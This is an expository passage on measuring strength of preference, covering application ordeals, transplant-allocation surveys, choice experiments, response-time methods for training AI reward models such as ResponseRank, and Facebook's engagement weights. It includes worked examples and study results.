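The closures reduced applications by a tenth and awards by about a sixth. If the burden had mostly put off people with weak claims, awards would have fallen by a smaller share than applications. If the closures did not affect the people who still applied, those who gave up would have been about 1.6 times as likely to qualify as the average applicant. Some people may instead have applied without help and made a weaker case, but the burden would still have kept benefits from people who would otherwise have received them. The closures had the largest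 effects on people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Deshpande and Li conclude that crowding at the remaining offices mattered more than the extra travel.

The Kenyan burden was a regular errand that almost anyone could manage, so whether people did it depended mostly on whether they wanted chlorine. A disability claim requires complicated paperwork, and people with little schooling or poor health are often the least able to complete it, so their failure to finish is weak evidence of how much they need the money.

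### What it costs to exaggerate

An advantage of queues over ratings and written appeals is that a claimant can't pretend to have waited. If everyone has to wait the same five hours, she also can't wait longer to make her need look greater. She can exaggerate only by turning up when the aid is worth less to her than the five hours, and that leaves her worse off.

The case for making people queue is weaker when more effort earns a larger reward. Suppose the aid goes to whoever waits longest, and two claimants think it is worth 10 and 9 hours of waiting. The first has to wait nine hours to outlast the second, and ends up better off by the equivalent of only one hour. People with free time also have an advantage in such a contest, just as rich people do in an auction.

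Applicants can still misstate everything except the burden itself. In Indonesia, officials visited most of the households that had passed the interview at the registration site and repeated the test at home. Only about 68% passed again. Some of the others may have hidden a motorbike at the interview, but a test this imprecise would also give some different results by chance. The researchers estimated that about half of all households understood which possessions counted. They calculated that if all households had understood this, better-off families with modest-looking houses would have applied more often, and the aid would have gone to households about 5% better off on average. Officials therefore gained something by not publishing the formula, but this protection weakens as people learn how the test works.

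Burdens also stop working when claimants can pay somebody else to bear them. Suppose that a person will stand in a queue for 0.5 an hour. The claimant who values the aid at 4 can then hire him for five hours at a cost of 2.5, so the queue no longer keeps her out. It now measures willingness to pay, which is biased towards the rich. Officials can also weaken a burden by granting exemptions. Alatas and colleagues tried to make the burden heavier in some villages by requiring both husband and wife to attend, but anyone who couldn't bring a spouse could easily get a letter of exemption.

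Writing is one of the most common burdens of applying for something, and language models can now do it. When applicants write their own applications, an employer can infer from a carefully tailored one that the applicant spent time on it, and so probably wants the job and may be good at it. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they were not.

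Galdin and Silbert then used a model of this market to simulate the extreme case in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, examines what happened when another online job platform introduced a tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access to it sent better-tailored letters and heard back from employers more often. But across the platform, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51%, though only a minority of applications used the tool. Employers relied more on reviews of workers' past jobs, which a language model can't write as easily.

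Both studies are mainly about ability, and only indirectly about how much someone wants a job. But the same loss affects any institution that treats a long or careful letter as a sign that the writer cares. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that by late 2024 language models were helping to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. A bank or regulator that prioritizes detailed complaints will increasingly reward people who use such a tool.

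Making writing easier also helps some of the people whom ordeals wrongly exclude. If a language model can guide someone with little schooling through a disability claim, it removes a burden that, on Deshpande and Li's evidence, kept out many who qualified. The agency would receive more claims, and to screen them it would have to rely more on checking and less on the difficulty of the form.

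## Repeated choices between outcomes: setting priorities for heart transplants

A government can learn people's views on decisions that will probably never affect them, such as who should get a donated heart, by asking them to choose repeatedly between outcomes that are each better in some ways and worse in others. Queueing shows how much people want something for themselves, but it is hardly a practical way to measure these views.

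In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used such choices to find out what people want from the American system for allocating hearts, then trained software to allocate them accordingly. The team included computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University and heart surgeons from the Medical University of South Carolina.

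The US transplant network already consults the public about the scoring rule it uses for lungs and is considering for hearts. Anyone can take part by comparing two attributes of patients, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and saying which should count for more if everything else is equal. Zilberstein and colleagues object that these questions are about the rule and not its results. Someone who thinks distance is unimportant may not know that surgeons have less than four hours to transplant a heart.

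### Forty choices between two transplant systems

The researchers shared their survey with members of academic communities. Of the 48 people who started it, 22 gave up, after about eight questions on average. Among the 26 who finished, 14 had a doctorate and 15 lived in the Northeast. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the country has about 26 large transplant centres, but that doesn't make the sample representative.

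Each question showed two versions of the national system, each described by six outcomes. Respondents could choose either version or answer "too close to call". In one example, option A gave more hearts to patients from poor areas, while option B kept more patients alive on the waiting list.

The researchers assumed that each respondent scores a system by placing each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying it by a weight and adding up the results, with the weights totaling 1. Each answer rules out some possible weights. If there were only two outcomes, life years and waiting-list survival, the only unknown would be the weight on life years. The first question would offer two options that the respondent would score equally if that weight were one half. If she chose the option with more life years, her weight on life years would have to be larger, so the next question would offer a pair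 that she would score equally at a higher weight. With six outcomes, the researchers needed an average of 40 questions to pin down a respondent's weights, with a range of 17 to 74.

They then averaged the 26 sets of weights. The table applies the averages to the example question.

| Outcome | Option A | Option B | B's lead as a share of the range | Average weight | Lead × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
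| Years of life gained per heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | +0.04 | 0.37 | +0.015 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 53.5% | 67.4% | +0.28 | 0.28 | +0.077 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.004 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor areas | 62.6% | 57.2% | −0.09 | 0.09 | −0.008 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | +0.01 | 0.10 | +0.001 |
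| Miles travelled per heart | 854 | 805 | +0.05 | 0.04 | +0.002 |

Option B comes out ahead by about 0.08, almost entirely because of waiting-list survival.

Life years have the largest weight, at 0.37, while fairness to disadvantaged patients and short journeys each have weights of 0.10 or less. These weights depend on the ranges the researchers chose. The 0.37 is the value of going from 5 life years per heart to 22. If the scale had stopped at 13.5, the same preferences would have given life years half as much weight relative to everything else. Trade-offs between units are easier to interpret. On the average weights, one more year of life per heart is worth as much as 4 percentage points of waiting-list survival, or about 15 points on the transplant rate for patients from poor areas.

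The averages also don't show how much respondents disagreed. The weight on patients who are hard to match averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, a few respondents must have cared about this far more than the rest.

### How well the weights predicted other choices

Each respondent then answered ten more questions, which the researchers did not use to fit the weights. The respondents' fitted weights predicted 76% of their answers, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". The figure rose to 94% when the researchers also counted wrong predictions as correct if the margin was below 0.1. This test is generous, because the margin in the example question is 0.08, so either answer would have counted as correct for a respondent with average weights.

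Half of the respondents had typed reasons for some of their choices. The researchers gave three language models each of these people's earlier answers and reasons, and had the models predict the person's ten extra answers. The models got between 65% and 73% right, or between 72% and 79% when they also received the fitted weights. Predictions from the weights alone were 82% right.

Zilberstein and colleagues take this as support for adding up weighted outcomes. The support is modest, because the difference between 82% and 79% is four answers out of 130, and two of the three language models were small. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, tested simple formulas on another kind of choice. They asked Israelis for their ideal public budget and then had them choose between pairs of budgets that departed from it. None of five standard formulas for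 how much people mind such departures consistently predicted most participants' choices. Many people, for example, minded a cut more or less than an increase of the same size.

The researchers tested their new policy in a simulation based on real patients and donors from April to December 2019. With the averaged weights, the current American rules scored 0.308 and the new policy scored 0.441. An allocation with perfect knowledge of the future would have scored 0.466, so they report that the current rules achieve 66% of the best possible score and the new policy 95%.

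These percentages depend on where each scale starts. If waiting-list survival counted from 0% instead of 50%, with each percentage point worth the same as before, the percentages would be 79% and 97%, even though the same patients would have received the same hearts. The gaps between the scores would not change. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between the current rules and perfect foresight. A policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain closes 77% and needs no survey.

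### Discrete choice experiments

The heart study is a variant of the discrete choice experiment, a method used by economists, marketers and health researchers. Its mathematics comes mostly from Daniel McFadden, one of the economists who put a price on lost recreation in Prince William Sound. In the 1970s McFadden applied the logit formula to San Francisco area commuters' choices between cars and buses, and used the result to forecast what share would take a new railway, BART. His forecast of about 6% turned out to be right, while the official forecast was 15%. In the 1980s the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere began to offer people invented options, so that researchers could control how the options differed.

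A kidney study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, shows the steps.

1. The researchers choose the attributes that describe each option. They described patients by the years of life they would gain, their years on the waiting list, their elderly dependents, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight.
2. They set levels for each attribute. Years gained could be 0, 5, 10, 20 or 25, and years waited could be 1, 3, 5 or 7.
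3. They combine the levels into choice sets, in this case pairs of patients competing for one kidney. The levels allow 2,880 different patients and over 4 million pairs, so nobody can answer them all, and most studies use a sample.
4. They find the coefficient for each attribute that makes the respondents' choices most probable.

Suppose that a respondent sees many pairs of patients who differ only in that one would gain ten more years of life. She gives that patient the kidney 73% of the time, which is a gap of 1 in the logit formula, or 0.10 for each year gained. When two patients differ only in that one has waited four years longer, she also favours that patient 73% of the time. This is again a gap of 1, or 0.25 for each year waited. The ratio gives her trade-off:

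0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5

One more year on the waiting list matters as much to her as 2.5 more years of life. She should therefore find it hard to choose between a patient who would gain 20 years and has waited 1 year and a patient who would gain 10 years and has waited 5. If the second patient had waited 7 years, she should choose him about 62% of the time. In a real experiment, all the attributes vary at once, and a computer estimates their coefficients together. If one attribute is a price, the ratio of another attribute's coefficient to the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay for that attribute.

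Zilberstein and colleagues departed from this method in two ways. They chose each question based on the respondent's earlier answers, so that fewer questions were needed, and they assumed her answers were correct to within a small margin instead of modelling how often she would waver.

### Choosing the best and the worst

Choosing between two options yields only one comparison. In best-worst scaling, which Louviere developed in 1991, a respondent sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, this settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the two middle items unknown.

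Suppose Fay compares five aims for the transplant system. She sees every possible group of four, so each aim appears four times. An aim's score is the number of times she picks it as best minus the number of times she picks it as worst, divided by four.

| Aim | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More years of life | 4 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
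| Fairness to disadvantaged patients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster transplants | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Shorter journeys | 0 | 4 | −1.00 |

Fay never has to turn her feelings into a number, so it doesn't matter whether she gives nines freely or rarely goes above a seven. She also can't say that every aim is extremely important, because she has to pick a worst one in each group.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with ratings on 3,207 English words and phrases. They paid online workers to judge how positive each term was, either by rating it from −4 to 4 or by picking the most positive and most negative of four terms. Each method used about 64,000 judgements. The researchers split each method's judgements at random into two halves and scored the terms separately from each half. The correlation between the two sets of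 scores was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

The difference was larger for difficult items, such as positive phrases that contain a negative word ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. When workers rated the same term twice, they gave a different number 37% of the time. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many judgements to match the reliability of the full set of ratings. But each judgement meant reading four terms and making two choices, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how much effort that took.

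Fay's scores depend only on how she ranks the outcomes, not on how strongly she prefers one to another. If she had only slightly preferred life years to waiting-list survival, she would still have picked life years every time, and the two scores would still be +1 and +0.25. The scores can reflect the strength of a preference only if she sometimes chooses inconsistently, or if the researchers pool the answers of many people who disagree.

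### Strength or consistency

Discrete choice experiments also estimate the size of a gap from how consistently respondents choose, and this causes their most serious problem. Suppose Fay's fitted coefficients are 4 for survival and 2 for waiting time, while another respondent's are 2 and 1. Both trade survival against waiting time at the same rate. But when two patients differ only by one unit of survival, Fay chooses the patient with the advantage 98% of the time and the other respondent does so 88% of the time.

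Fay may care twice as much as he does, or she may care the same amount and answer with half the randomness, perhaps because she was concentrating while he was cooking dinner. The fitted coefficient is the strength of the preference divided by the amount of randomness, so a coefficient of 4 can come from a strength of 4 and a randomness of 1, or a strength of 2 and a randomness of 0.5. More questions of the same kind would not show which is true, because how often someone reverses a choice depends only on the same ratio. The trade-off between two attributes doesn't have this problem, because the randomness cancels out when one of a person's coefficients is divided by the other.

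An AI system that serves many people can't rely on trade-offs alone, because it also has to decide how much each person counts. Suppose a developer fits weights to the choices of Fay and Gus, who have opposite priorities.

| | Survival | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | 4 | 2 |
| Gus | 1 | 2 |
| Average of the fitted weights | 2.5 | 2 |
| Fay, rescaled to total 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Gus, rescaled to total 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
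| Average of the rescaled weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the developer averages the fitted weights, the result favours survival. That is right if Gus really cares half as much as Fay, but if he was only distracted, he loses influence for no good reason. Normalising, which means rescaling everyone's weights to the same total, prevents this, but it also gives Gus as much say as Fay if he hardly cares at all. Zilberstein and colleagues normalise, so their average treats the 26 respondents as caring equally about heart transplants. As with a fixed budget of votes, the answers don't show that they do.

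### The same patients on another day

People often change their answers to questions of this kind. In the kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants about the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order and position of the details. In the larger of their two experiments, with 82 people, participants gave the same answer 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On pairs that divided people, participants departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time across the two experiments.

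Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, and did so more often when more of the patients' attributes conflicted, with some favoring one patient and some the other. A random-utility model predicts this pattern, because such patients are close in value.

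Even after allowing for the difficulty of each pair, the researchers found that people who considered more attributes answered less consistently, as did people who took longer to answer, though to a lesser extent. A developer who averages fitted weights may therefore give less influence to the people who think hardest. The evidence for this is uncertain, because someone who answers at random will seem to put a little weight on everything and can be mistaken for someone who thought carefully.

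Some participants also changed their priorities. Over the sessions, many came to rely more on the attribute that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they believed. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their minds about whether an attribute should matter while explaining their view of it. One said a patient's ability to work was irrelevant, then used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

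Such changes make the fitted weights less useful. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable, and for the least stable group it generally rose as more time passed after training. Each person in the heart study was questioned only once, so we can't tell whether the 26 sets of weights would have been the same a week later.

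### Acting as if one outcome were all that mattered

A respondent can exaggerate in these surveys by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the option with the shorter journeys. She loses nothing by doing this, because the patients whose life years she gives up are imaginary.

Suppose that one of the 26 respondents works for a hospital that would gain from a rule favouring nearby patients. Her honest weight on distance is 0.2, and the average weight is 0.04. If she follows that rule in her answers, her weight becomes 1 and the average rises to 0.07, so she alone nearly doubles the importance of distance.

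Normalising at least limits her to one twenty-sixth of the total. If the researchers averaged raw logit coefficients, she could distort the average much more, because somebody who never departs from a rule has no finite best-fitting coefficient, just as an infinite gap best fits a single comparison. Her weight would then depend on where the software stopped, and it could exceed everyone else's combined.

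The result also depends on how the weights are normalised. Zilberstein and colleagues report weights that total 1, but also describe a version in which the squares of each person's weights total 1. If one respondent puts all her weight on life years and another spreads his evenly over the six outcomes, life years get 58% of the combined weight under the first method and 41% under the second. The second method gives more total weight to people with several priorities, so it reduces the influence of anyone who reports a single priority, whether or not the report is sincere.

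A median would resist her better, as it did with the formality ratings, but the medians for separate outcomes may not total 1. If three people each put all their weight on a different outcome, the median for every outcome is 0. The researchers could rescale the medians to total 1, but then a false answer about one outcome would affect the others. The same problem arises when people vote on how to divide a city's budget. As Amster and colleagues explain, theorists have devised more elaborate medians that keep the total fixed and still reward honesty. But their proofs assume that people judge budgets by a particular formula, and the Israelis' choices cast doubt on that assumption.

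Researchers could also hide the survey's purpose, because people who don't know that their answers will shape a policy have no reason to distort them. This might work once in a university study, but it would not work for the transplant network, which invites the public to take part because the answers will influence the rules. Knowing this, a hospital or patients' group could tell its supporters which attribute to favour.

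Such answers would also be hard to detect. The ten extra questions in the heart study measured how predictable each respondent was, and someone who always picks the shorter journey is perfectly predictable. A developer who kept only the most consistent respondents would keep that person and drop some honest ones.

None of these studies was designed to detect exaggeration, and their respondents had little to gain from it. The kidney participants who came to rely more on one attribute were choosing between invented patients, so they were probably not trying to gain influence. If people with a stake in the result showed the same pattern, researchers could not tell from their choices alone whether they were exaggerating, tired or sincerely convinced.

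## Quick answers as signs of strong preference: using response times to train AI

Fay's choices between transplant patients could not show whether she cared twice as much as another respondent or just wavered half as much. But a computer that records her choices can also record how long each one takes, without any extra effort from her. People usually decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option, and slowly when the two are close. Kaufmann and colleagues use this pattern to train reward models with a method called ResponseRank.

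### Why strong preferences are quick

Psychologists explain the pattern with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 to describe how people retrieve memories. In the model, someone choosing between tea and coffee keeps a running tally that starts at 0. Evidence for tea moves it up, evidence for coffee moves it down, and random noise moves it either way. She picks tea if the tally reaches an upper threshold, a, and coffee if it reaches −a. The tally's average speed, called the drift (m), equals the gap in value between the two drinks.

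P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2am))

mean time = (a / m) × tanh(am)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap multiplied by 2a. The threshold in the table is 1, and the table leaves out the time she needs to read the options and press a key.

| Gap in value | Picks tea | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
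| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices are a good guide to small gaps, but they are less useful when the gap is large. Someone with a gap of 2 picks coffee about twice in a hundred choices, and someone with a gap of 3 about once in four hundred, so an observer would need a great many choices to tell them apart. The mean response time falls by almost a third between the same two rows. A single time is still a weak clue, because with a gap of 2 the times have a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.32.

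*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop where most users skip most of the recommended products. A list of skips barely shows which products they dislike and which they nearly bought. A quick skip suggests dislike, and a slow one suggests the user was tempted.

Response times can also separate strength of preference from caution, which choices alone can't do. Suppose two labellers each pick the better answer 88% of the time, but one takes 0.76 time units on average and the other 3.05. In the model, the first has a threshold of 1 and a gap of 1, and the second has a threshold of 2 and a gap of 0.5. The second matches the first's consistency only because she waits for more evidence before deciding.

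The gap still has no absolute size, because doubling the size of someone's random jolts, threshold and gap in value would change neither her choices nor how fast she makes them. So the model measures each person's strength of preference relative to the randomness in her own thinking, much as the logit formula does.

### From times to rankings

ResponseRank assumes much less than the drift-diffusion model does. It requires only that, within a group of similar comparisons, quicker answers tend to go with larger gaps. It works in four steps.

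1. The developer sorts the comparisons into groups, usually one for each labeller.
2. Within each group, the developer ranks the comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest.
3. The developer adds a dummy entry with a gap of 0 at the bottom of each ranking. This tells the reward model that the preferred answer in every comparison should score higher than the rejected one.
4. The developer trains the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

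The last step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time. An entry's chance of coming first is exp(its gap) divided by the sum of exp(gap) over all the entries. The model then repeats this for second place with the remaining entries, and so on.

Suppose a labeller took 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another. If the reward model gives both a gap of 1, her ranking has a probability of 0.42 × 0.73, or 31%. If it gives the quicker one a gap of 1.7 and the slower one 0.5, the probability rises to 0.67 × 0.62, or 42%. Training therefore favours a larger gap for the quicker comparison. The Bradley-Terry model ignores the times and gives her two choices a probability of 53% in both cases, so training with it would do little to separate the gaps. The two methods are identical when a group contains only one comparison, so a developer can mix labels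 that have times with labels that don't.

The ranking stays within a group because people work at different speeds. If one labeller takes two seconds over a hard choice and another takes eight over an easy one, a single ranking would put the first labeller's weak preference above the second's stronger one.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in simulations, using datasets of 50 comparisons from five groups that worked at different speeds. The ordinary model predicted 76 to 78% of new choices correctly, depending on how they generated the data, and ResponseRank predicted 78 to 82%. When they put all the times into one ranking, accuracy fell to 70 to 73%. (Their tables show this version clearly behind the ordinary model, although they write that it stayed slightly ahead.) When they shuffled the times at random, accuracy fell to 67 to 69%, so misleading times are worse than none.

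In the same simulations, ResponseRank matched the ordinary model with 61 to 83% of the data. The saving was smallest in the simulation that generated response times with a drift-diffusion process, which is probably the most realistic of the three. Accuracy in that simulation rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

### What happened with real labellers

The researchers also tried ResponseRank on MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of chatbot answers. Four people labelled each pair, and the dataset records how long they took. They trained reward models with several kinds of ranking and scored them on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

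| What the ranking was based on | Score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (ordinary training) | 52.6 |
| Response times | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Labellers' own reports of a clear or slight preference | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four labellers | 55.6 |

Real response times were no better than a random order, and both were about five points worse than ordinary training. The agreement ranking, which doesn't use response times, did best.

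Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the link between speed and agreement was faint because of the labelling form. The recorded time also covered rating how helpful, truthful and harmless the answers were and writing justifications for the preferences. For the typical labeller, time had a correlation of 0.47 with answer length and only −0.08 with agreement, meaning that quicker decisions went with slightly more agreement. Comparing only answers of similar length weakened the second correlation to −0.05. The link between speed and agreement therefore came partly from long answers, which took longer to read and divided people slightly more.

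The researchers treat agreement as the nearest thing to a true measure of preference strength, but it measures how many people share a preference, not how much any of them cares. All four labellers would probably agree about the spelling mistake in Whitfill and Slocum's example. The agreement ranking matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four labels instead of one. The extra labels don't explain the whole gain, because feeding the agreement scores directly into ordinary training raised the score by only half a point, which could be chance.

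The researchers also discarded ties, which made up about 26% of the labels and are the labels that most clearly indicate a weak preference. They suggest that a later version of the test could use ties as signs of a small gap.

### Better evidence, mostly from simpler choices

Li, Zhang and colleagues studied a system that has limited time with a user to find the option she likes best. It asks her to compare pairs, drops the options that seem to do badly and continues with the rest. To learn the size of a gap from choices alone, the system should ask about close pairs, where people waver, but those questions take longest. In the table, a question with a gap of 0.5 takes nearly twice as long as one with a gap of 2.

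Their method instead divides the average choice by the average response time, counting a choice of tea as +1 and a choice of coffee as −1. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals m / a. The ratio makes quick, one-sided answers informative, but response times add little when the two options are almost equally preferred. The researchers fitted the model to each participant's data from three published experiments, then simulated how those people would answer the system's questions. Adding response times consistently made the system more likely to find the best option, though the simulated answers followed the drift-diffusion model by construction.

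*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the idea to the large datasets that AI developers use, where nobody picks the questions in advance and each pair may appear only once. It proves that the error in a simple reward model grows exponentially with the size of the gaps when only choices are used, but only polynomially when response times are added. As the table shows, someone picks the worse option about once in 400 choices at a gap of 3 and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 5, so choices give almost no evidence about the size of a large gap. The mean response time still differs, falling from 0.33 to 0.20.

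Their method makes a rough first estimate of the gaps and the expected times, then refines the gaps in a way that largely cancels errors in that estimate. It beat choice-only training in all their tests, including one on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. But in that test a scoring model replaced the people, and a drift-diffusion process generated both the choices and the times. The tests therefore show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. The researchers also assume that all labellers share the same values and the same threshold, an assumption that the two labellers who were right 88% of the time would violate.

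Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used real response times from an earlier experiment in which people made repeated choices between sums of money paid at different dates. The researchers fitted each person's preferences to 100 of her choices and predicted another 40, getting 6% of them wrong on average. They report that using response times gave better predictions than using choices alone, and made people look more patient. About 95% of the actual times fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, which is less impressive than it sounds because it suggests that the model expected people's times to vary more than they did.

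Other laboratory studies support this. John Clithero found in 2018 that a model fitted to both choices and response times predicted people's later choices better than one fitted to choices alone. *Revealed Strength of Preference* (2019), by Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich, examined questions that every participant answered the same way. Ranking the participants by response speed still predicted how they would choose on other questions. This is the most encouraging evidence for comparing strength of preference between people, because their choices on the original questions were identical. The study also found that response times helped predict whether someone would reverse a choice when facing the same question again.

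Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021) asked in *Time Will Tell* what an observer can conclude about people's preferences without knowing how the randomness in their choices is distributed. Someone might pick coffee on six mornings in ten after hesitating, and tea on the other four immediately. Her choice frequencies suggest that she prefers coffee. But if quick choices reflect large differences in value, tea may be slightly worse than coffee on most days and far better on the rest, which could make it worth more to her on average.

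Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that coffee is worth more to her if, at every point in time, she is at least as likely to have already picked coffee as tea. Here the condition fails for coffee because her quickest choices are all tea, and it fails for tea because she picks coffee more often overall, so the observer can't tell which she prefers. With stronger assumptions about the randomness, response times can also reveal her preference between options she never compared. For instance, if she picks tea over water faster than she picks juice over water, she prefers tea to juice.

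Echenique and colleagues point out that these results are mainly about which option a person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. The results also depend on the assumption that a stronger preference always means a quicker choice.

### What else makes people fast or slow

The laboratory tasks were easy to read and people did them many times, whereas chatbot answers can run to several paragraphs. Tiredness, boredom, practice and pay also change people's speed. Grouping by labeller accounts for fixed differences, such as a person's usual pace, but not for changes during a session. A developer could also group by session, but each group would then have fewer comparisons to rank.

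Carefulness is a more serious problem because it can reverse the signal. Suppose a labeller has a gap of 0.5 on a trivial question and uses a threshold of 1. On an important question her gap is twice as large, but she is anxious to get it right and raises her threshold to 2. She takes 0.92 time units on average to answer the trivial question and 1.93 to answer the important one, so ResponseRank would usually rank the important question lower, although she cares about it more.

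Whitfill and Slocum's example probably works the same way. A labeller notices a spelling mistake at a glance, but needs to think, or look something up, to see that a piece of medical advice is dangerous. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements equal weight. Using response times could give the spelling correction more weight, which would be worse than the equal weighting they were meant to fix.

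Habit can make people answer quickly even when they hardly care. In the drift-diffusion model, a habit amounts to starting closer to one threshold. A shopper who is indifferent to a product, but starts halfway from the neutral point to the "skip" threshold, will skip it three times in four and take 25% less time on average than if she had started at the neutral point. A shop that used speed to measure preference would mistake some of these skips for dislike.

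People may also be slow because both options matter to them. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research linking longer response times to harder thought about valuable but conflicting options. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who took longer were somewhat less consistent, so a developer who gave more weight to fast, consistent answers would give the least weight to the most thoughtful respondents. In some settings, more time suggests a stronger preference. On a social network, for example, a longer look usually counts as more interest.

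### Answering fast on purpose

A labeller can't pretend to have answered quickly, just as claimants in Indonesia could not pretend to have queued. But she gives up nothing by answering quickly, and if she is paid by the task, she earns more per hour by doing so.

The labeller who wants the model to recommend her brother's products can pick any answer that names them as soon as it appears. If a group contains two of her comparisons and the reward model starts with equal scores for all the answers, ordinary training pushes the scores apart with a force of 1/2 for each label. ResponseRank uses a force of 2/3 for the quicker label and 1/6 for the slower one, so the quicker one gets four times as much influence.

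Ranking each labeller's response times only against her own limits what she can gain by answering quickly. If she answers everything in one second, the ranking is meaningless and none of her answers gains on average. If she wants comparisons about her brother's products to rank higher, she has to answer others more slowly. But this is a weak deterrent, because she can leave a page open while she does something else, and she loses influence only on questions she doesn't care about.

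The same limit prevents comparison between people. Someone who cares a lot about every pair and someone who is nearly indifferent to all of them both have a fastest and a slowest answer, and their rankings count equally. Konovalov and Krajbich's results suggest that a developer could compare people's times directly if everyone did the same simple task. But that would remove the limit, and a labeller could then increase the influence of all her labels by answering quickly.

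A developer could reject answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the text. This would catch the crudest attempts to exaggerate, but not a labeller who skims for a product name and waits until the minimum time has passed. Keeping the method secret might help for a while, but people already draw conclusions from how fast others decide. A 2024 study found that observers could infer how generous or selfish someone was from the speed of her decisions alone.

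Some evidence suggests that people change how quickly they respond to mislead others. In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (2023), Konovalov and Krajbich studied buyers and sellers who bargained over a price. Buyers who turned down a good offer in the hope of a better one tended to hesitate, so a slow refusal was a sign to the seller that the buyer might pay more. This gave buyers a reason to refuse quickly, which they did under some conditions but not others.

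Rewarding speed could do damage even if labellers never try this. On one of the MultiPref tests, ranking everyone's times together did worse than using a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that consistently fast labellers may have given poor labels, or that the ranking may have treated preferences between long answers as weak because those answers took longer to read. If labellers learned that quick choices counted for more, even those with no interest in steering the model would have a reason to read less carefully.

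## Clicks, reactions and watch time: how Facebook weighted its users' signals

Labellers know that a developer will use their answers, but most Facebook users in 2018 did not know that an angry reaction counted as much as five likes. Outsiders learned the weights in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the US Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

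Facebook's feed has to choose from more than 1,000 posts per person per day, according to Facebook (2021). For each post, separate models predict how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The company then combines the predictions into a score and shows the posts with the highest scores first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Each w is the weight of an action and each P is its predicted probability. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a similar leaked formula from TikTok that also adds expected viewing time.

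A user who is more likely to act on a post presumably wants it more, much as choosing an option more often indicates a larger utility gap in a random-utility model. Some actions also get larger weights in the formula because they are treated as signs of a stronger preference.

### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interactions between friends and family over videos and articles consumed passively. He cited research suggesting that passive use was worse for people's well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes memos that record another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might stop using Facebook.

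Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the points for the first half of 2018.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

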